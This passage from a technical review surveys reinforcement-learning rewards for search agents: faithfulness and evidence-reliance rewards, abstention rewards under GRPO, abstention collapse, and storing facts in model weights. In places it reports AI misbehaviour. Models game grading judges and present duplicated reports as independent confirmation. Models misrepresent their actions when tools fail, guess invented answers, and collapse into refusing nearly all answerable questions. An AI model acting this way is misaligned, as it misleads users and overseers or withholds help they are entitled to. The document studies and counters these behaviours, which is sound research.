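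A model might use a passage without mentioning it in its reasoning, so a low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence. It does mean that a reader can't trace the answer to its source through the reasoning.

Xu and colleagues then added faithfulness to the reward. The best version of their reward gives 1 for an exact match and up to 0.05 for information–think faithfulness. They left out think–search faithfulness because existing models already scored well on it. To avoid calling a large judge model during training, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on most of them to imitate its judgments. The smaller model agreed with one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 test examples.

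Timing turned out to matter. These are averages over seven datasets:

| Training | Exact match | Information–think faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Faithfulness reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Faithfulness reward phased in after the first epoch | 44.7% | 69.7% |

Xu and colleagues think that rewarding faithfulness too early limits the model's exploration. Delaying the reward improved accuracy but lost nearly half of the gain in faithfulness. They conclude that faithful reasoning helps the model find correct answers, but the results on individual datasets only weakly support this. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the delayed reward raised exact match from 38.1% to 42.3%, one of the largest gains, but raised faithfulness only from 34.9% to 35.4%, so something else must have produced most of the improvement in exact match.

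The model that supplied the training reward also scored the final results, so some of the increase in faithfulness may come from learning to write in ways that this model scores highly. The separate Claude judge evaluated the original models but not the newly trained ones.

### Taking the evidence away

Judging the text cannot show whether the model would have given the same answer without the passages. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes a search that only confirms a remembered guess from one that changes what the model does next. Its method rewards steps according to how their probability changes when the retrieved evidence is present.

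Cheng, Ma and colleagues test dependence on evidence more directly by deleting the retrieved passages just before the answer and having the model answer again. If the answer changes, they count the original as relying on evidence. In a separate test, they ask the question without search to find out whether the model already knows the answer.

Running both tests on every rollout would be expensive. The researchers instead train two small classifiers to predict the results from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The reward for a correct answer is then

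r = 1 + 0.6 · d · (1 − b) − 0.02 · c, if the model searched

r = 1 + 0.5 · b, if it did not

Here d is the predicted reliance on evidence, b is the predicted chance that the model can answer closed-book, and c is 1 if the model searched more than once and 0 otherwise. The reward is 0.05 for a wrong answer and −0.1 for an invalid one.

Suppose the model probably doesn't know the answer, so b = 0.1. A correct answer after one search earns 1.49 if it relies heavily on the passages (d = 0.9), but 1.05 if it hardly relies on them (d = 0.1). If the model probably does know the answer (b = 0.9), answering directly earns 1.45, while searching once and relying heavily on the passages earns 1.05. An outcome reward would be 1 for all four answers.

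The reward depends on the classifiers staying accurate as the model changes. After 150 training updates, the original classifier for evidence reliance had an AUC of 0.589 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on the 3-billion-parameter model. Classifiers refitted during training still scored 0.878. GRPO makes classifier errors more serious because it can turn tiny reward differences between correct answers into full-sized advantages, as it can with the verifier's 0-to-10 ratings.

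The same annotators found that 5.0% of correct Search-G1 answers lacked support, compared with 17.2% for Search-R1. When Search-G1 was trained without the reliance term in its reward, the figure was 18.3%, so that term appears to account for the improvement. These results are stronger evidence than a model judge's scores because the annotators used neither the classifiers nor the deletion test.

But each method's 180 answers came from the questions it had answered correctly, so the samples may have differed in difficulty. On the same 600 questions, 6% of Search-R1's answers and 3% of Search-G1's were correct but unsupported after a search. That is about 21% and 10% of the correct answers each method gave after searching. The reward still reduced unsupported answers, but by a factor of about two rather than more than three.

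A simpler method, training a model with GPT-5 judging how well the evidence supported each rollout, did nearly as well as the classifiers. On the 600 shared questions, 3% of answers were unsupported with either method, and grounded accuracy was 0.355 with GPT-5 and 0.360 with the classifiers. The main advantage of the classifiers is that they avoid calling a large judge during training.

### Whether process rewards are worth their complexity

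The studies' results differ most clearly on accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that the plain outcome reward usually matched or beat methods that credit individual steps. Cheng, Ma and colleagues found that all the alternatives they tested, including GiGPO and IGPO, which both teams tested, beat Search-R1. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 scored 35.2% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, while the alternatives scored between 38.0% and 45.3%.

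However, their version of Search-R1 adds a bonus of 0.5 to the plain outcome reward for correct answers given without searching, and the models, training data and corpus also differ. Search-G1's own accuracy gain was mostly limited to the kind of question it trained on. After training on Natural Questions, it beat Search-R1 by 10.1 points on that dataset but by less than one point on each of the other three, and those smaller differences could be due to chance.

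For accuracy, the case for process rewards is modest. The cleanest evidence for them is the gain that Huang, Hou and colleagues found, because the questions had evidence in the corpus and the training conditions matched. But that gain was about three points, no larger than many of the gains that Zhao and colleagues got by repairing the corpus or changing the batch size. Developers would do well to check the corpus and batch size before adding a more complicated reward.

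The case for rewarding the use of evidence is stronger for grounding. Zhao and colleagues measured final accuracy and search quality, but not whether the passages supported the answers, so their results don't show that an outcome reward is enough. The human audits of Search-G1 suggest that rewarding the use of evidence can reduce unsupported answers, even when accuracy on new kinds of questions hardly improves.

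A reward for grounding can also lead a model to make its answers appear better supported without any additional evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes training a model on a grounding reward alone, with no reference answers. It warns that a model may learn to present several copies of one report as independent confirmation.

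Grounding also does not guarantee that an answer is true. In another test, Cheng, Ma and colleagues replaced the correct answer in the retrieved documents with a false one. Search-R1 kept its original, correct answer in 4.9% of cases and Search-G1 in 3.4%. The researchers consider the lower figure better because it indicates that the model relies on the documents. However, this reliance produces a false answer when the documents are wrong and the model's memory is right.

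## Rewarding "I don't know"

A search agent that relies on its documents still needs a good response when the documents don't contain the answer. Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the full reward, but an exact-match reward gives it 0, the same as a false answer. Training on exact match therefore gives an agent no incentive to say that its search failed.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring teaches guessing

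If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with probability p of answering correctly earns p on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever it has some chance of being right, even if the model picks a birthday at random. Kalai and colleagues point out that this also holds for models with search, because the scoring still rewards a guess when the search yields no confident answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, so developers who choose between models by benchmark score also favor guessing.

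GRPO updates the weights according to this incentive. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains one right answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers. Under exact match, the right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven rollouts each have −0.38, so training discourages abstentions as strongly as errors. An abstention can never have a positive advantage under this reward, because it always gets the lowest possible score.

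Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, measured how often a search agent abstained before and after training. They took a copy of Wikipedia, removed the passages that answered certain multi-step questions, and told the agent it could abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before training. After 100 steps of training with the Search-R1 recipe, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the run.

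### Putting a price on wrong answers

The usual remedy is to penalize errors. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, the average reward for answering is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Answering beats abstaining only if this is above zero, which means

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.75 for λ = 3. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average when λ = 1 and loses 0.6 when λ = 3. To get a threshold t, a developer sets λ = t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the question itself. A well-trained model could then answer a question when the threshold is low and decline the same question when it is high.

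Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used λ = 1 with GRPO. They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B over the four sets:

| Training | Retrieval | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
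| TruthRL | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With retrieval, TruthRL gave 28.9 points fewer wrong answers than the right-or-wrong reward, but also 7.8 points fewer right ones. Abstaining at random on as many questions would have reduced right answers by about 19 points. Without retrieval, the trained model got no more questions right than the original, and it improved by declining questions it would have got wrong. Qwen2.5-7B lost more right answers, with its closed-book accuracy falling from 22.7% to 18.6%.

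The reward works because each abstention is judged relative to the rest of its group. With λ = 1, the group's mean reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention scores 0, so its advantage is positive if wrong answers outnumber right ones and negative in the opposite case. During training, the model abstained more and more in groups with no right answers, and less and less in groups with at least one.

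Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, which move the threshold to 0.25 and 0.75. On CRAG with retrieval, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions with a reward of −0.5, 24.0% with 0 and 33.7% with +0.5. They conclude that 0 is best. But their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, equals the average reward when abstaining earns 0, so we would expect that setting to do well.

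### How GRPO changes the penalty

A developer who wants a model to abstain below 75% confidence would set λ = 3. GRPO may not respect that choice, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are wrong and one abstains. The mean reward is −7λ/8, so the abstention lies 7λ/8 above it. The standard deviation is √7 · λ/8, and the abstention's advantage is

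(7λ/8) / (√7 · λ/8) = √7 = 2.65

Yang and colleagues prove that the penalty cancels out in every group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions. The model still learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers, however large the penalty is.

The size of the penalty λ still matters in groups that also contain right answers. With two right answers, one abstention and five wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is +0.44 at λ = 1 and +0.90 at λ = 3. But a model that often fails produces many groups without a right answer, and in those a small penalty encourages abstention as strongly as a large one. A penalty of 0.1 should make a model abstain only when its chance of being right is below 9%. Yang and colleagues used this penalty with standard GRPO, and within 50 steps their agent abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions.

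*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that large penalties can have the opposite problem. Suppose a model nearly always abstains on a question, and a group contains seven abstentions and one answer. That answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever λ is. On average, training then encourages answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. At λ = 3, an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, yet GRPO makes it more likely. TruthRL avoids this distortion because it uses λ = 1, where the intended threshold is already 50%.

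One remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division, and not the subtraction, as the step that changes what the method optimizes. Without it, the lone abstention among seven wrong answers has an advantage of 0.09 at λ = 0.1 and 2.6 at λ = 3. Yang and colleagues found that λ then worked as a dial. Raising it from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention on questions with deleted evidence from 31.3% to 44.9%, and lowered accuracy on the unaltered corpus from 24.7% to 20.9%. (Abstention was well above zero even at λ = 0 because the training included questions with deleted evidence, on which abstaining earned 1.)

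### When a model stops answering

Even without the division, the model can learn to abstain on every question, which is a more serious failure. Che and colleagues show that if the model answers a question with probability a, the reward and the KL penalty both act on the choice to answer or abstain with a strength proportional to a(1 − a). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand tries. By then, the reward does little to teach the model to answer again, even with the KL penalty weakly pulling it back toward its original behavior.

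Training can teach the model to abstain on every question if answering them all would lose points on average. The hard questions push the model toward abstaining, and because the same weights handle all questions, it also stops answering the ones it knows.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a version of reinforcement learning without the division. The model used its first token to choose whether to answer or refuse. In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 questions that it could answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The collapse did not happen when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

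A developer could easily miss this, because the average reward rises from a negative number to zero as the model stops answering. They could detect the problem by counting how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

TruthRL did not collapse. Che and colleagues suggest this may be because answering every question would not have lost points on its training data. That is plausible with retrieval but less so without it. The Llama model trained on the right-or-wrong reward answered every CRAG question from memory and got 42.8% right, which would lose points at λ = 1. The TruthRL model still answered 55% of those questions. Forcing the choice onto the first token may make a collapse more likely than letting models refuse in their own words, but Che and colleagues did not test this.

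Their solution is to make the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence, c. The reward is

R = α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term makes it best to report the true chance of being right. After training, the developer picks a threshold and withholds any answer whose confidence falls below it.

The first term is necessary because a reward for honest confidence alone can favor bad answers. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while one that gives a wrong answer on purpose and reports 0 earns 1. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still earns 1. This reward improved both accuracy and confidence in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. However, the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activations,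 so they did not show that a model can learn to state it in words.

### Adapting the reward to each question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, address abstention in search agents, which tend to invent an answer when retrieval fails. Their method, Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above r.

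A fixed reward r for abstaining worked badly. At r = 0.05, an agent trained directly from Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 99.9% of test questions, although answering had the higher expected reward whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation probably contributed. In the groups of 16 that the researchers used, one abstention among 15 wrong answers has an advantage of +3.87 whether r is 0.05 or 0.9. An agent that had first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model did not end up abstaining on nearly every question, but it lost a good deal of accuracy.

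AWA-RL instead sets r separately for each question. The researchers first measure how often an agent trained without any abstention reward gets the question right. If that share is p, the starting value is

r = 1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage answering. For a question that the agent gets right 30% of the time, the reward r for abstaining is 0.70 at γ = 1, so abstaining is better, and 0.21 at γ = 0.2, so answering is better. The two options have equal expected reward when the agent's chance of answering correctly, p, is 0.5 with γ = 1, or about 0.25 with γ = 0.2.

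The program then adjusts r during training by comparing how often the agent abstains with how often it should under the formula. If the expected rate is 20% and the actual rate is 60%, an r of 0.21 falls to −0.39 (before smoothing). Abstaining then scores worse than a wrong answer, which pushes the agent back toward answering. This works even in groups with no right answers, because GRPO's division removes the size of r but not its sign.

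Here are the results for the agent that started from imitation, averaged over three sets of multi-step questions:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed, r = 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed, r = 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

With γ = 0.2, precision (the share of attempted answers that were right) rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy over all questions fell by only 2.3 points. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to about as many errors but four points fewer right answers, so adapting the reward helped. The advantage mostly disappeared when the agent abstained more often. AWA-RL with γ = 1 gave 2.0 points more right answers than a fixed reward of 0.6, but also 1.8 points more wrong ones.

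Changing the reward for each question also has the side effect of raising the group's mean reward on hard questions, which lowers the advantage of right answers. *TIAR* (2026) reports that a reward of this kind reduced accuracy by 0.76% compared with the fixed scheme of +1, 0 and −1. To guard against excessive abstention, *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards "I don't know" only when the agent's reasoning has reached its limit, and suspends that reward early in training so that the agent doesn't use it as a shortcut.

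In an independent test, Yang and colleagues ran the released AWA-RL model on questions whose evidence had been deleted, and it almost never abstained. With a limit of four searches, 59.6% of its attempts on one test set ended with a request for a fifth. Raising the limit to eight increased its abstention rate only to about 0.5%. It also abstained on about 1% or less of ordinary questions, including some from the three sets that Zhang and colleagues had used. The released weights may come from a different setting of γ, or the behavior may depend on details such as the number of passages per search. Either way, developers can't assume that the published abstention rate will hold in another search setup.

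### Training with broken tools

Developers can also create situations in which the correct response is to admit failure. OpenAI did this when training GPT-5's reasoning model. Earlier models had invented information when a browsing tool was unreliable, so OpenAI gave the model tasks that needed a tool, then disabled the tool or made it return error codes. It rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. OpenAI did the same with coding tasks that were impossible to complete and with requests that lacked something essential, such as an image.

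In a test with broken browsing tools, GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. When the experimenters removed the images from questions about charts, the rate was 9% for GPT-5 and 87% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training. But such large drops on tests that closely resemble the training tasks suggest that it helped.

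The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable or leave out necessary information. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, and o3 on 44%. Unlike an error code, a question with a false premise gives no obvious sign that something is wrong, and neither does a search that returns relevant pages without the answer.

### Measuring over-abstention

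A model that refuses everything would score 100% on a test that counts only missed abstentions. Precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct, can also be high for a model that rarely answers. Yang and colleagues tested MADAM-RAG, a system in which several copies of a model debate the retrieved documents. Across seven sets of questions, it reached 55.7% precision by abstaining on 66% of the questions, and it answered only 18.9% of all questions correctly.

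Zhang and colleagues therefore combine precision and accuracy in a score they call RA-F1, the harmonic mean of the two. If a model attempts T of N questions and gets C right, precision is C/T, accuracy is C/N, and

RA-F1 = 2C / (T + N)

Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, so it raises the score if p, the chance of answering correctly, is more than half the current RA-F1. AWA-RL's best RA-F1 was 0.585, at γ = 0.2. At that level, a guess raises the score on average if it has more than about a 29% chance of being right. This threshold corresponds to a penalty of only 0.41 for a wrong answer.

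Penalizing wrong answers differently changes the ranking. If we subtract wrong answers from right ones, as Wei and colleagues do, γ = 0.2 scores 25.0, behind γ = 1 at 29.9 and the fixed reward of 0.6 at 29.7. The best method therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and reporting the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions lets readers apply their own penalty.

Even these three shares don't show whether a model abstains on the right questions. Yang and colleagues test this by asking the same questions with the evidence present and with it deleted. When the prompt allowed abstention, Search-R1 abstained on 30.2% of questions with the evidence present and 36.6% with it deleted, so its abstentions depended little on whether the answer was available. Their own Llama model, trained partly on questions whose evidence had been deleted, abstained on 25.0% with the evidence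 present and 52.5% with it deleted. Some abstentions are reasonable even when the evidence is present, because the model may not have found it.

They also estimated how many right answers the Llama model lost by abstaining on ordinary questions. It abstained on 33.7% of them, and a version of the same model trained on exact match answered 19.6% of the skipped questions correctly. By this estimate, about four in five abstentions avoided a wrong answer.

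## Carrying the gains into answers given without search

Abstaining spares users some false statements, but training would help them more if the model also answered more questions correctly from memory. Training can improve closed-book answers by storing new facts in the weights, making facts already there easier to recall, or teaching the model to withhold facts it is unsure of. A single factuality score does not distinguish between these three effects.

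### Telling storage, recall and withholding apart

Forcing the model to answer every question removes the effect of withholding answers. If its accuracy is then no higher than before training, the model has only become more selective about which questions it answers. This is roughly what happened with Binary RAR.

Asking each question many times helps to separate recall from storage. If a model has a chance p of answering correctly on each try, the chance of at least one right answer in k tries is

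pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model gives the right date for someone's birthday 2% of the time, a single answer is nearly always wrong, but the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right (pass@256) is 99%. Training that raises single-try accuracy to 60% improves it thirtyfold but hardly changes pass@256, because the fact was already in the weights. If single-try accuracy is zero before training, pass@256 starts at zero too. Pass@256 overstates knowledge on questions with few plausible answers, since a model that tries often enough will hit the right one by luck.

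The clearest test of whether a model has stored new facts is to ask it about events after its training data ends. A model whose data ended in 2025 can't learn about Bernardo Silva's 2026 move to Real Madrid through better recall alone.

| What training changed | Accuracy when forced to answer | Pass@256 | Accuracy on facts newer than the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored new facts | Rises | Rises | Rises, if they include such facts |
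| Improved recall | Rises | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Taught withholding | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

### Storing retrieved facts in the weights

Ordinary search training does not store what the model reads, because the update skips the retrieved passages. *R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a step meant to store it. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, marks each piece of its reasoning as recalled or searched for, and receives a reward for a right answer. When a rollout succeeds, a second model receives the question and the retrieved passages, and writes a new chain of reasoning that reaches the answer without searching. If that answer is right, the main model learns to reproduce this reasoning from the question alone.

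On the Silva question, for example, a rollout that found a page about the transfer would become a text in which the model simply recalls the transfer. Unlike a reward of 0 or 1, this text contains the missing fact. The program minimizes

L = −J + μ · L_M

where J is the usual reinforcement learning objective with the passages masked, and L_M is lower when the model assigns more probability to the rewritten texts. The weight μ keeps the second term from dominating, which could lead the model to ignore the search engine.

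Song, Jiang and colleagues also reward the model for searching less. Among the right answers to a question, the ones that used the fewest searches get a bonus equal to twice the variance in the number of searches, up to a cap. If four right answers used 1, 2, 2 and 3 searches, the variance is 0.5 and the answer with one search gets a bonus of 1.

The trained model made 42.9% fewer searches than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it scored up to 4.3% higher than a strong baseline. But it could still search during these tests, so it may have searched less because it had stored facts or because the bonus taught it to search less. Testing it on the rewritten facts with the search engine switched off would separate the two explanations. The method also relies on every search result being correct, so the model can store errors as well.

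In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model stores facts newer than its training data. They collected about 170,000 Chinese news articles from June and July 2025, after Qwen3's training data ended, and translated them into English. Their method copies the model's feed-forward layers, the parts that other research has linked most closely to stored facts. The original layers stay unchanged and the copies store the news. A small router chooses whether the original or the copy processes each token.

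Training has three stages. The model first learns to predict the text of the articles, which changes only the part of the copied layers reserved for memory. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to respond to a question by writing out a relevant fragment of an article from memory, followed by the answer. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards right answers and fragments that closely match the original text. The 10,000 test questions came from articles used in the first stage but not in the other two. These are the results for Qwen3-8B in English:

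| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, from memory | 6.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the articles | 26.9% |
| RING without reinforcement learning | 28.4% |
| RING, rewarding only the format and the answer | 32.2% |
| RING, also rewarding the fragment | 35.1% |
| Original model with the top search result | 33.8% |
| Original model with the best search method tested | 39.5% |

Most of the 28-point gain came before reinforcement learning. The last stage added 6.7 points on articles it had not used, so it must have improved the model's recall of facts it had already stored. The gain was largest for text the model had memorized well. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 41.2%, three points above the best search method with the same model.

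Closed-book accuracy on new facts improved, but the 8-billion-parameter model still got about 65% of the questions wrong. Adding new articles also requires more training, whereas a search engine only needs to index them. The fragment the model writes can look like a quotation even when it is distorted.

### What learning new facts does to old ones

Training a model on new facts can make it get facts wrong that it used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it consistently got right and 8,000 it never got right. They then tested it on other facts it had consistently got right before fine-tuning, and counted each wrong answer as a hallucination.

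| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Accuracy on the other known facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, prevented most of this drop but stopped the model from learning the new facts.

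The researchers address this with self-distillation. They save a copy of the model after one pass over the known facts. As training continues on both sets, a penalty discourages the model's output probabilities from moving away from the copy's. This penalty is closely related to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. With it, accuracy on the other known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. A penalty on changes to the weights worked much less well.

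To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts about invented places. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Learning a million of these facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with codes. In tests with 10,000 facts, they also mixed one or two random codes into the names, and accuracy fell steadily as the names became more realistic.

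They explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has an internal representation k, and each possible answer has an output direction u. Learning that a new subject j has the answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by about

Δs = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. The last factor is large for Bergadena and Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model toward answering that Milan is in Greece. The factor is small for a random code and Milan.

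This is a concern for R1-Searcher++ because its rewritten texts can contain facts the model had to look up, and the texts are about real people and places whose names resemble others in the model's memory. RING reduces the risk by keeping the original layers. As successive batches brought the total to 100,000 articles, accuracy fell from about 27% to 12% with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed above 30% with RING.

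Interference may not be the only cause of the lost accuracy. In FLAME, Lin, Gao and colleagues attributed the loss to the model learning to write details that are unfamiliar to it. Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on facts that the model used to get right, so their tests would miss an increase in invented answers to questions it never could answer.

### Rewarding the model for not searching

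Some methods reward a model for answering from memory when it can, without teaching it new facts. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, found that the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model searched on every question in seven test sets, although they estimate that it could have answered 27.6% of the questions without searching. They report the same figure for a separate model trained without a search engine, so it is unclear whether the estimate reflects Search-R1's own memory.

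The simplest remedy is to reduce the reward slightly each time the model searches. With a deduction of 0.05 per search, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 33.2% accuracy, compared with 38.1% for Search-R1. The model had learned to skip searches even when it could not answer correctly from memory.

AdaSearch trains a model to answer questions and to decide whether to search in separate stages. In the first stage, the model answers each question several times from memory and several times with search. GRPO compares the answers from memory only with one another, so a correct one gets full credit even if searching works better on average. The researchers then sample new answers from memory from this model and label a question as answerable from memory if at least half of them are correct. In the second stage, the model gets a reward for predicting that label. In use, the model decides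 whether to search before it answers.

The Qwen model averaged 36.0% and a Llama model of the same size averaged 39.0%, each about two points below Search-R1, with 34% to 38% fewer searches. When they answered from memory, the Qwen model was right only 45% of the time and the Llama model 53%. Searching would not have fixed most of these errors, because otherwise total accuracy would have fallen further below Search-R1's. But a user can't take the absence of a search as a sign that the answer is reliable.

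In *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, with a penalty for searching. About a third of its 5,000 training questions were answerable without search. When either this mix or the penalty was removed, the model soon searched on nearly every question. With both, it averaged 54.6% on five tests, compared with 51.6% for the original model when made to search twice on every question. The trained model also used about a third fewer searches.

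On two of these tests, the share of questions that the model answered correctly without searching rose after training. Wu and colleagues interpret this as better use of internal knowledge, but the share can also rise just because the model searches less often. Suppose a model could answer 30% of the questions from memory but searches on all of them. The share is then zero. If the model stops searching on a random half of the questions, the share rises to 15%, although the model can still answer only 30% from memory.

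### Searching the model's own memory

*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to search without a search engine. The model writes a query, then writes the passage that a search engine might have returned, and continues reasoning from it. On the perfume question from Search-R1, it would write a query for Britney Spears's birthplace and then write the passage about McComb from memory. A right answer earns a reward of 1, or 0.9 if the format is wrong. A wrong answer earns 0.1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise. The training update skips the passages, as in ordinary search training. Skipping them improved the results even though the model had written them itself.

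The researchers first checked how much the untrained models could recall. On Bamboogle, a set of hard two-hop questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one right answer in 1,024 tries on 87.2% of the questions, two and a half times its single-try score. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. Choosing the most common answer barely improved on a single try, so the model could often produce the right answer but gave a wrong one more frequently.

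These are average exact-match scores on six datasets:

| Training | Search engine at test | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | None | 20.7% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with ordinary reasoning | None | 26.5% | 38.6% |
| SSRL | None | 35.2% | 43.1% |
| Search-R1, better of two versions | Google | 32.6% | 40.4% |

Part of the improvement over the untrained models may come from learning to phrase answers the way exact-match scoring requires. The second row is a better comparison because that model also trained on reference answers. SSRL beat it by 8.7 points with the smaller model and 4.5 with the larger one, so writing out imagined search results seems to help recall.

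The claim that SSRL beats search training is weaker. Starting from the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Fan and colleagues got 28.2% from Search-R1, whereas Lin, Chen and colleagues got about 40% on the same six datasets. Fan and colleagues trained their Search-R1 model with Wikipedia but tested it with Google, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Another experiment trained the smaller model on the benchmarks' own questions, without the reference answers, and rewarded it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Its average score rose to 56.1%, which is surprising because choosing the most common answer had barely helped before training. This reward also reinforces any error the model makes consistently, so the result needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

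### Practicing recall without reasoning

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can improve recall comes from *Beyond Reasoning*, whose models answer directly from memory. The researchers removed every test question that asked about the same fact as a training question, so a model could not score better just by memorizing answers during training. They also compared reinforcement learning with several other methods. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

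| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 4.2% |
| Imitating reference answers | 51.8% | 23.7% | 22.1% | 4.0% |
| Imitating its own right answers | 53.7% | 27.0% | 21.2% | 4.0% |
| DPO | 52.4% | 22.9% | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 59.9% | 34.1% | 22.3% | 3.9% |

Across three models, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 10 points on the first three datasets. With SimpleQA included, the average relative gain was 27%. Even a model with 72 billion parameters gained about 15 points on Natural Questions. Training on one dataset also improved accuracy on the others, except in combinations involving SimpleQA. On PopQA, however, the Qwen model did almost as well when trained to imitate reference answers, so the advantage of reinforcement learning depends on the questions.

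The grading may have exaggerated the gains somewhat. Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human ones on 200 answers. It never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it rejected some that people accepted, which made up 11% of the answers from before training and 5% of those from after. If the sample was typical, about six points of the measured improvement came from answers becoming easier to recognize as correct. That estimate is rough, and it would still leave most of the gain on Natural Questions.

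The researchers also sampled 128 answers to each question from the original models. Of the questions that a model's most probable answer got wrong, training corrected about 84% when at least 65 samples were right, about 52% when 9 to 16 were right, and 6% to 13% even when none were. On Natural Questions, one or two tries after training often did as well as 16 or 32 before. With 256 tries, the trained and original models differed little, as we would expect if training mainly improved recall.

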